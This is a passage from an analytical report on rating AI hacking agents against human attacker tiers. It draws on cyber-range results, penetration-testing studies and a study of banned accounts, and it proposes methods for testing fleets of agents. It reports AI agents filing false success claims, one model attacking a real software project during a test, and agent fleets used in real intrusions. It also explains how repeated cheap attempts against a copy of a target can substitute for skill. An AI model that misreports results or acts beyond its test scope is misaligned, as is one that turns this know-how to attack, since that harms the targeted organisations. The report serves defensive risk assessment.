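Lohn's model also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn. Copies of an agent run by one operator can share everything, so the model makes such a fleet look too weak. Lohn also ignores that a repair made after catching one attacker may stop others who relied on the same weakness, and this omission makes the fleet look too strong.

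### What constant checking is worth

Endurance helps when a target is vulnerable only some of the time. Suppose a company accidentally exposes a system six times a year, at random moments, for three days each time. An attacker who checks every 30 days has a 3/30 = 10% chance of catching any one exposure, and a 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, chance of catching at least one in a year. An agent that checks constantly would catch all six.

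The advantage depends on how long the exposures last.

| How often the attacker checks | At least one catch a year, open for three days | At least one catch a year, open for three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 47% | 2.5% |
| Every 7 days | 96.5% | 10% |
| Every day | 100% | 55% |
| Constantly | 100% | 100%, if three hours is long enough to get in |

Constant checking makes a very large difference against a company that corrects its mistakes within hours. If the company is slow to correct them and one exposure is enough, a person who looks once a week is nearly as effective as an agent that never stops. An assessor should therefore give endurance more weight when the likely targets correct mistakes quickly.

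But constant checking isn't new. Lohn notes that attackers have already automated network scans, and an ordinary scanner can run around the clock. An agent adds something when it can recognise a mistake that no scanning rule covers, or exploit one at any hour without a human operator. An assessor should count only these cases towards a higher tier, because an OC1 amateur could run an ordinary scanner.

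### Where scale can replace skill

More attempts make up for less skill when failed attempts take few resources, are independent of one another and go unnoticed. In that case, the operator can make many attempts (large N), the target is probably within the model's reach, and each attempt's chance of detection (d) is small compared with its chance of success (s).

In most real cases, whether more attempts can make up for less skill depends on whether the target is stateful, a distinction drawn in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). A stateful target keeps a record of what an attacker has done, like a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. A non-stateful target can be reset, like a program that the attacker has downloaded and can restart at will. The paper's calculations give the attacker one try at a stateful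 target and repeated tries at a non-stateful one.

The paper also points out that hackers usually know right away whether an attack has worked, which makes retries more useful than in fields where someone has to pick the right answer out of many wrong ones. In its tests on hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students, less than $36 of computing raised a model's success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting point. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure worked best, ahead of plain repetition.

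Even without a defender, some jobs gain little from parallel attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped most on question-answering and least on tasks such as programming, where the model works in an environment that keeps its earlier changes. This is probably because long jobs build on earlier steps, so short runs all stop before the difficult part. Intrusions tend to be long jobs of this kind.

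| Activity | Are failures cheap? | Are they independent? | Are they unseen? | Should scale raise the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of the target's software | Yes | Partly, since copies may miss the same flaws | Yes | Often |
| Searching public websites for leaked passwords | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Sometimes, if an ordinary scanner would miss them |
| Trying one known exploit on thousands of organisations | Yes | No, it fails wherever the flaw is fixed | Often not | No, record the throughput |
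| Guessing passwords on one login page | No, accounts lock | Partly | No | No |
| Moving through a closely monitored network | No | Partly | No | Rarely |

An operator can also combine the activities. A fleet might fail 10,000 times on a private copy of a program, find an exploit that works, and then use it once against the real target, so the victim sees a single skilled attempt. The exploit_agent framework, which drafted exploits from software patches, worked somewhat like this. In such a case, repeated attempts have produced skill, and an assessor who counted only the attempts in the victim's logs would miss how the attacker got it.

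This works only as far as the attacker can copy the target. Anyone can download popular web software, but a company's internal network, its alert settings and the habits of its security staff are much harder to reproduce.

### How defenders change the numbers

Defenders can influence each parameter. The table starts from the strong target with a 2% risk of exposure per failed attempt, where the fleet's chance of success was 11%, and changes one parameter at a time.

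| Parameter | What the defender does | Change | Fleet's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Adds another independent layer | 5 to 6 steps | 3.5% |
| p | Hardens every layer | 30% to 20% | 1.6% |
| d | Improves monitoring and links related alerts | 2% to 4% | 5.7% |
| N | Locks accounts and limits attempts | 1,000 to 10 tries | 2.2% |
| c | Adds a control the model may be unable to pass, such as a physical security key | 100% to 50% | 5.4% |

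Hardening looks best in the table, but it may also cost the most because it means improving all five layers at once. Monitoring is more effective than it looks in the table. In Lohn's example with 100,000 attackers, raising the detection rate from 5% to 10% per attempt cuts the chance of at least one break-in from 99% to about 1% when the calculation allows for luck.

Defenders can slow an attack down too. Lohn models the chance that an intruder gets through n layers before detection as e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate of detection and τ is the time the intruder needs for each layer. If detection takes as long on average as breaking one layer, λτ is 1, and an intruder gets through five layers 0.7% of the time. An agent that works twice as fast gets through 8% of the time, which helps the operator about as much as making 12 times as many attempts. To slow agents down, Lohn suggests human approval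 for risky actions, limits on data transfers and account lock-outs. He also doubts that AI will speed up everything, because an attacker who sends a phishing email still has to wait for somebody to open it.

The number of layers of defence is the parameter that defenders are most likely to overestimate. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number of defences can offset exponential increases in attempts. In one of his examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk of a break-in at 0.1% against five attackers. By his formula, keeping the same risk against a million attackers would require about 25 such defences. That increase is small compared with the growth in attackers, but 15 more security products is a lot for a real company, and Lohn acknowledges that extra defences can slow down work and annoy users.

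The layers also have to fail independently. If one stolen administrator password gets an intruder through four of them, the company should count those four as one. The example with five steps would then have only two layers, and a single try would succeed 9% of the time instead of 0.243%. Even with the 2% risk of exposure, the fleet would succeed about 83% of the time.

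## Test a fleet, not a single run

Calculations about repeated attempts depend on how often one try succeeds, how often a failed try gives the attacker away, and whether the model can do every step. Only testing can supply these inputs. Tests can also check the common assumption that agents have shallow skills and make up for it in numbers. The hypothetical fleet of 100 copies fit that assumption, since its copies could exploit known flaws but couldn't find new ones. The best models of late 2026 no longer fit it, though many cheaper ones still do.

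### Leading models on AISI's hardest range

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

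Each agent started on a machine that could reach the network but had no password for it. AISI gave the agents only a goal, which was to recover the stored, scrambled password of the administrator account for the research systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
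| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so the run doesn't count against the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol is capable enough to nearly complete The Last Ones, AISI's older simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it when AISI tested the model in April 2026. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In eight months, the leading models went from sometimes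 beating a weakly defended network to beating a hardened one every time.

The Astra models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in any earlier range. AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

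Several things made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation.

The most important problem for a placement is a misconfigured router, which let an agent disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected servers directly. AISI had meant the agent to break into outward-facing machines first, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one.

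In other ways the range may have been harder than usual, because it had no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that many companies have. AISI also thinks that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

Even with these allowances, the Astra models are not shallow. RAND's OC2 attacker is one broadly capable professional, who would probably not develop new techniques drawing on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography in under a day. OC3 therefore looks like a fair minimum for the models' depth of skill, though a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra fits within OC1's limits of several days and $1,000.

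Their skill still has a ceiling. In the FrontierCyber tests, Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. (GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels may not match what is difficult for a model.)

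### Cheaper models may still be shallow

Most attackers don't have an Astra model with its safeguards off. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it linked to hacking frameworks combined with either cheap open models or access to other models through illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

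AISI's tests of open-weight models are consistent with this. On the cyber range The Last Ones, these models trail the leading closed models by about seven months. GLM-5.2, the model the Cairn operators used most, performs about as well there as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before any model had finished the range. GLM-5.2 therefore probably gets stuck partway through even a weakly defended network.

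Cheap models allow many attempts. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run on a range cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, an operator could buy about 140 DeepSeek runs. That would help against many weak companies, but all 140 runs might stop at the same step against a hardened one.

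An operator also cannot fully make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk, studied this trade-off in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The paper estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much computing when it runs to perform as well. It also found that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens, and that models trained with more computing gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks.

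An assessor who calls cheap models shallow should date the judgement. If the seven-month gap held, open models would match the Astra models around the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its earlier comparison can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability, so they may take longer. But it also says its tests may slightly understate what open models can do now, since it didn't tune the models for the evaluation.

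### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Cyber ranges seldom show how people would do on the same network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten professionals with several agents on a live network of about 8,000 machines in the computer science department of a large research university.

All participants had a student-level account and the same kind of starting machine. The professionals received $2,000 each and committed at least ten hours. The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model launches sub-agents to pursue leads and a separate module checks findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

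The score added points for how hard each flaw was to find and exploit and for how serious it was. The table shows five of the 15 entrants that scored.

| Entrant | Rank | Score | Valid findings | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 of 13 | About $60 for a typical tester |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 95.2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | $18 |
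| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | – |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | – |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and a scaffold called MAPTA refused the task, and a third agent stalled while exploring the network.

It's easy to mix up this study's results for different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as a person. The version that cost $18 an hour beat half of them, and nearly half of its reports were false. In one kind of false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password when the server had just sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports.

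The agents did better at following many leads at once. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents in parallel, while one of the best professionals noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that every professional missed. Their browsers couldn't load its outdated page, but ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could load it anyway.

The human professionals did better than ARTEMIS when a task required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten found a way to control Windows machines through a remote-access page, while ARTEMIS struggled with the page and reported minor faults in it instead. The best professionals were also more likely to use one break-in to gain further access, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on.

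When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore probably recognising a promising weakness rather than exploiting it. An operator who knows what to look for could partly fix this by giving the agent similar hints.

The study supports placing the agents at roughly OC2 skill, with two reservations. RAND gives an OC2 attacker several weeks, but the professionals the agents were compared with had only about ten hours. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, so current ones should do better.

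### What a bigger token budget buys

A test that stops an agent too early can make it look less skilled than it is. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the narrow hacking tasks took budgets of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that the leading models could complete with 80% reliability. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so an assessor who used the smaller budget would have understated the length sevenfold.

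Bigger token budgets also weaken the link between an operator's skill and the results. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on AISI's ranges when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the operator needed no particular technical ability to get them. RAND lists money and skill as separate attributes, but an amateur with a capable model can substitute money for skill.

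This works only for models with room to improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models stopped making progress on The Last Ones before the budget ran out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently couldn't get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. The other three were still improving at 100 million tokens, so their scores are minimums.

A rising curve doesn't always mean that tokens are replacing skill, either. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates that effect from the extra compute that larger tasks need. A long job takes more tokens because there is more work to do, just as it takes a person more hours. In both cases, an assessor has to let the agent run long enough to finish.

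Small token budgets are still useful for comparing models, but they are a poor basis for placing a model in a tier. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in some tests because recent models otherwise succeed so often that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

### How to test a fleet

A fleet test should show what an operator could achieve with a given amount of money and time. It needs an isolated network, because Mythos 5 attacked a real software project when AISI left internet access on during a test.

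#### Fix the budget and the time limit

The tester should set both limits for the whole fleet before the first run, because a limit per copy would let total spending grow with every copy added. For example, to test whether a fleet can do the work of an OC3 team on an OC2 budget, the tester would allow it $10,000 in total, enough for 59 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

Time and token limits can determine a test's result. If AISI had stopped every Zero Energy run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have become failures. A limit of 50 million tokens would have had the same effect on GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run used 73.1 million. Testers should record when each run succeeds and how many tokens it has used by then. They can then use one set of long runs to get a good estimate of the success rate under any shorter limit.

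#### Use many copies and many targets

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, which puts its success rate on that network above 78%, with 95% confidence. This doesn't establish a similar rate on other networks. Ten runs on each of ten other networks would help estimate how well it does elsewhere, while another hundred on Zero Energy would not.

A few failed runs are also weak evidence about a fleet, because a fleet of many copies may succeed where a handful would all fail. If early runs all fail, the tester should continue on a few of the targets before concluding that a fleet would fail too. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that continues tests where the estimate is uncertain and stops them where it is stable.

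The tester should restore each network between independent runs so that one attacker doesn't get credit for another's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

#### Vary sharing and defenders

Testers should let the agents in some fleets share discoveries and prevent it in others. When agents don't share and each has its own copy of the network, the tester can run 50 of them once, then draw random groups of five, ten or 20 from the results to estimate how smaller fleets would do without running them separately.

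This shortcut fails once copies share information, because each copy's result then depends on the others. It also fails when all the copies face the same defenders, since one copy can set off an alert that locks out the rest. In both cases the whole campaign counts as a single observation, so the tester has to repeat all of it to get another.

Testing fleets is expensive. A campaign of 50 copies at $168 each costs $8,400. Running three repeats on five networks, with and without sharing and with and without defenders, takes 60 campaigns and costs about $504,000. Stopping each campaign at its first success would save some of that. A tester with less money could skip the campaigns with defenders but no sharing, because a real attacker has good reason to let the copies share.

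Tests should also vary the defenders, because their quality can matter as much as the attacker's. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran the same attack plan against two organisations at once, a government services body and a water utility. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within two to 20 minutes. Nobody at the other responded, and CISA's testers read its security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

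An agent tested only against the second organisation would look very stealthy. So a fleet test needs at least one team of defenders that is alert and well staffed, and the testers should report how many people were on duty and at what hours.

#### Record more than break-ins

CISA's testers took over the entire Windows network at both organisations, including the one that had caught them, so recovery after a block is worth measuring separately. The tester can cancel a stolen password or disconnect a machine halfway through the attack, then record how long the fleet takes to get back to where it was. The tester should also record whether one copy recovers while the others wait for its solution.

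For detection, two times matter: from the first hostile action to the first alert, and from the alert to a response.

The tester should check every claimed success against evidence from the network. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, scores models from network traffic and machine logs instead of the models' own claims. This also shows how many findings are false.

The record should include each human intervention, including hints, approvals and restarts, and how long it took. Restarts are easy to forget because they feel like maintenance, but an agent that stops every six hours until someone restarts it has an endurance of six hours.

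#### Estimate how alike the copies are

An average success rate doesn't show whether copies fail together. Suppose a fleet of ten copies attacks ten networks, with each copy trying every network, and half of all runs succeed. If each copy has a 50% chance on every network, all ten will fail on a given network only 0.1% of the time. If the chance is instead 90% on five of the networks and 10% on the rest, the average is still 50%, but all ten copies will fail about 17% of the time across the ten networks.

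The tester can tell these cases apart by calculating a success rate for each network. One measure of correlation is the variance of those rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. It is 0 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, and it would be 1 if the copies always succeeded or failed together. With only a few runs per network, chance alone makes the rates differ, so the tester should subtract the variance that chance would produce.

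The tester should also note the step at which each failed run stopped. If most stopped at the same step, adding runs with a different model is an easy way to find out whether the obstacle is the network or the model. The ARTEMIS version that came second used several different models as supervisors, though Lin and colleagues attribute its better result to stronger models and did not separately test whether the mixture helped.

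#### Repeat the test after a change

A new model is a reason to test again, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy but the Astra models succeeded in every completed run. The tester should rerun the old targets as well as add harder ones, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

A new scaffold can matter just as much. In Lin and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored 53.2 on a real network with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with Codex and 19.4 with CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of short hacking puzzles, the same model solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. A tester who tried the new scaffold only on puzzles would have missed its large improvement on the real network.

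#### Compare the fleet with people

To match a fleet to a human tier, the tester needs to know how people at that tier perform on the same targets. At $60 an hour, one professional working for three weeks costs about $7,200, so an OC2 comparison is affordable. An OC3 comparison, with ten professionals working for three months, would cost about $300,000 for a single network. Many testers will therefore have to estimate OC3 performance from expert judgement, and they should say so.

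### Signs of a bad assessment

A reader can often spot a weak placement without repeating the test. Five problems are especially common or damaging:

- **The assessor reports one best run.** GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took three times as long. The fastest time is a fair estimate for an operator who launches 12 copies together and needs only one to succeed, but that operator pays for all 12. At the fastest run's rate of spending, the bill would be about $600.
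- **Nobody defended the network.** Such a test can show depth of skill, but it can't show that an agent would remain unnoticed or recover after losing access. The assessor should leave stealth blank instead of assuming that it matches the agent's technical skill.
- **The assessor didn't count the attempts.** "The agent broke in" could describe one success in one run or one in 500. Abandoned and crashed runs belong in the count too, with a reason for each one the assessor excludes. AISI's explanation of GPT-6 Astra's missing twelfth run is a good example.
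- **The report doesn't state what people did.** Someone may have chosen the weak machine, supplied a password or told the agent that it was on the wrong track. Since hints alone helped ARTEMIS find flaws that it had missed, even small amounts of help can change a placement.
- **The assessor names a human tier without the attribute that earned it.** "OC4" might refer to the number of copies, the budget, or the ability to beat defences that stop ten professionals. Only the last is a reason to expect a stronger attack on a well-defended company. A usable placement would read more like this: "OC3 for depth of skill: with $10,000 and three days, 50 copies took over six of ten networks that had stopped individual professionals, with no human help and no active defenders."

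## Choose how to define the tiers

A careful placement of an AI agent fills a whole sentence, because the human tier in it needs the number of copies, the budget, the running time and the state of the defences beside it. A label that needs this much explanation may not be worth keeping. An assessor has five options:

- keep the human tiers and state which one the agent equals
- add a separate tier or category for agents
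- replace the ladder with a profile of several attributes
- define new tiers by scale and endurance
- drop tiers and estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the harm they do

One reason for change is that the human tiers rely heavily on skill, which may no longer separate dangerous attackers from the rest. Anthropic has published a large study relevant to this.

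### What 832 banned accounts show about skill

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to show what the user had done. They summarised each user's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques under 14 broad aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

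They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three parts:

- the user's threat profile
- how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted
- the observed or potential impact

Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so if any part is zero, the whole risk is zero. Guru and colleagues added the parts instead, to catch incomplete cases, such as a user who has built working malware with Claude but hasn't yet attacked anyone with it. The score therefore measures how worrying the AI's involvement is, rather than predicting whether an attack will succeed.

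Technical skill was a poor guide to the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of r = 0.28 with the remainder, which means skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Breadth of technique was a similarly poor guide, at r = 0.27. The score also did not differ measurably between people who used Claude through chat, the programming interface or a coding agent.

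The tasks people gave the model mattered more. Most people used it to prepare attacks, and 560 of the 832 used it to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

GTG-1002, the espionage group that ran Claude Code against about 30 organisations, scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold let the model chain many stages of an attack together.

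Every observation in the study fitted an existing MITRE ATT&CK category, but ATT&CK has no category for an agent that runs a whole attack, changes course by itself or picks its own targets. Two attacks could therefore have identical ATT&CK records even if a person typed every command in one and approved only a few decisions in the other. Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE.

The study is weaker evidence against skill-based tiers than it appears, because the score measures how much the AI helped, and a skilled attacker may need less help. Skill could therefore correlate weakly with the score and still largely determine who gets into a well-defended network.

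The sample covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, so it also leaves out anyone skilled enough to avoid detection and anyone running an open-weight model. Excluding the most skilled people narrows the range of skill in the data, which usually weakens a correlation.

The result for lateral movement follows partly from the scoring, which gives that activity a high weight. GTG-1002 is a single case, and what Anthropic knew about its victims and its links to a state could have raised two parts of its score whatever scaffold it used. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

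None of the published measures cover how many organisations a user attacked at once or how long an agent kept going, so the study can't support tiers based on scale and endurance. It does give good reason to record how independently an agent worked, since neither skill nor the number of techniques would have singled out GTG-1002.

### Keep the human tiers and state an equivalent

The best reason to keep the human tiers is that other security work already depends on them. RAND matched its security levels to them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to specify red-team exercises, in which a hired team attacks a company to test it. An exercise at OC5 would give that team insider passwords, physical access to buildings and full knowledge of the systems. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such exercises. Without the tiers,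 a company would need another way to decide how strong its hired attackers should be.

The main weakness is that a stated equivalent carries over expectations about people, such as how much time a defender will have to respond.

The tiers also do not transfer well from one purpose to another. RAND wrote its tiers for attackers who steal model weights. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) needed to classify people who use AI against ordinary companies, so they changed the assumed resources and capabilities and renamed the tiers AT1 to AT5. They warn readers not to treat the two sets as equivalent, but some readers will because both have five similar tiers.

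### Add a category for agents

Gekker and colleagues provide the best argument for a separate category, although they write specifically about agents that attack the company hosting them. Such an agent starts with broad access, like an employee. Companies monitor employees with methods that take a lot of staff time, which is practical when few people have that much access. Thousands of agents could overwhelm those methods.

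An agent can also coordinate with its copies and run thousands of probes in parallel without tiring. But without human help it can't plug in a USB stick, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook. No human tier combines these strengths and limits, so with a separate "agent" category, a defender would immediately know which precautions matter less.

A single tier for autonomous agents wouldn't tell a defender how strong an agent is. It would include both a cheap open-weight model that gets stuck halfway through a weakly defended network and GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a hardened network in every run. Wherever the tier ranked, it would overrate the first or underrate the second. Setting a floor at OC3, as the HACCA researchers do, avoids this problem but leaves weaker agents without a category. "Autonomous agent" is therefore more useful as a label added to an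 actor's tier than as a tier of its own.

### Replace the ladder with a profile

Zhang proposes a taxonomy with six attributes. An evaluator fills in all six before testing a model, so that the result refers to a specific kind of attacker.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into an existing product | Achieves things that experts thought impossible |
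| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more that keeps its knowledge when members leave |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities that can run for a long time |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

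Infrastructure has four levels and the other attributes have five each, which allows 12,500 different profiles. The advantage is that analysts can describe an unusual attacker without forcing it into a row designed for a different kind of attacker.

In Zhang's scheme, an amateur who launched the hypothetical fleet of 100 rented copies would have little prior knowledge, no organisation and only public infrastructure. The $30,000 and the three days would each rank at the second of five levels. This description is accurate, but almost every entry is low and none records the number of copies.

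They are missing because the taxonomy describes the people behind an attack. Zhang based the organisational levels partly on a study of 254 cases from a terrorism database, and defined prior knowledge as what an actor knows without AI. This makes sense for an evaluator who wants to find out how much a model would add to a given person's capabilities. An assessor who has to assign the agents themselves to a tier needs a second profile.

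A profile's main weakness is that it doesn't produce a decision. Zhang warns against letting any one attribute determine the overall risk, so the assessor has to weigh all six. If one attacker has more money and another has more time, a manager with a fixed security budget doesn't know which to prepare for.

### Define tiers by scale and endurance

Tiers for agents could be based on measures that describe them better than headcount does. The table below is an illustration. No organisation uses these tiers, and nobody has tested the boundaries between them.

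| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets worked at once | Up to 10 | 11 to 100 | 101 to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Time without human help | Under an hour | An hour to a day | A day to a month | Over a month |
| Best-defended target reached | A system with a known flaw that the owner hasn't fixed | A company with ordinary security | A hardened network with no active defenders | A hardened network with alert defenders |
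| Time before detection | Under an hour | An hour to a day | A day to a month | Over a month |
| Recovery after a takedown | None | After the operator restarts it | By itself, within a week | By itself, within a day |

These measures are useful because each can change what a defender does. If an agent works on thousands of targets at once, one victim's warning can help many others. If it needs no human help for days, companies should expect attacks to continue through nights and weekends. If it recovers by itself, disconnecting one machine isn't enough, and the victim may have to replace every stolen password at the same time.

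Two recent cases show how the table would work in practice.

| Measure | exploit_agent | The Hugging Face fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Targets worked at once | Unknown | Level 1: mainly one company |
| Time without human help | Unknown, though it needed no approvals | Level 3: four and a half days |
| Best-defended target reached | At least level 1: websites apparently missing a recent patch | At least level 2 |
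| Time before detection | Unknown | At most level 3: the company cut the agents off four days after their first known action |
| Recovery after a takedown | Unknown | Level 1: no known return to Hugging Face |

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but they get the lowest level for scale because they concentrated on one company. A national agency probably cares more about the number of targets, while a single victim cares how many useful attempts it faces.

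The fleet's levels, read down the column, are 1, 3, 2, 3 and 1. The main weakness of this option is that an assessor who wants one tier still has to choose the highest, the lowest or some kind of average, as with RAND's attributes. There is little reason to expect an agent's measures to rise together, since a cheap model can cover thousands of weak targets without being able to enter a strong one.

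The detection entry also depends on the victim, as CISA's test of two organisations showed, so comparing two agents fairly requires testing them on the same network against the same defenders.

Four of the five entries for exploit_agent are unknown. Investigators may find an attacker's server without learning how long its software ran or whether it could recover. Only tested agents could receive a full rating until reports of real attacks regularly include such details.

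The boundaries would also need work. RAND tied its tiers to different levels of defence, but nobody should act differently because an attack has 101 targets instead of 100. A better boundary for detection would depend on staffing. If nobody reads alerts until the next morning, a two-hour attack and an eight-hour attack may end the same way.

### Drop tiers and model the risk

A risk model estimates how much harm attackers will do in a year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them in a project led by the organisation SaferAI. The scenarios range from amateur phishing, which uses fraudulent messages, to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies four factors:

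- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each one makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

Small changes compound quickly in such a model. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, expected harm would rise about fivefold, since 1.5^4 = 5.06.

This approach also gets around the problem of whether a copy of an agent counts as an attacker. One operator whose 700 copies make ten attempts each produces 7,000 attempts, and so do 700 attackers who make ten each. The expected harm is the same, provided the chance of success is too. (Correlated failure may still change the spread of outcomes.)

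#### How SaferAI estimated the numbers

Murray and colleagues first used records of past attacks and expert review to estimate each factor, assuming attackers got no real help from AI. They broke an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK and multiplied the chances of completing each one. Then they asked estimators how the factors would change if AI could solve test problems of a given difficulty.

Nine human experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five different security experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and quantities matter most for a large fleet.

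With the best AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of change. This counts against basing tiers on scale for human attackers who use AI, the group the estimators had in mind. They expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit the number of attempts, but an agent that runs its own campaign might escape some of those limits.

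Some results are also hard to believe. For example, estimated risk fell in the espionage scenario, partly because the language model gave narrower uncertainty ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

#### What a total can and can't tell a regulator

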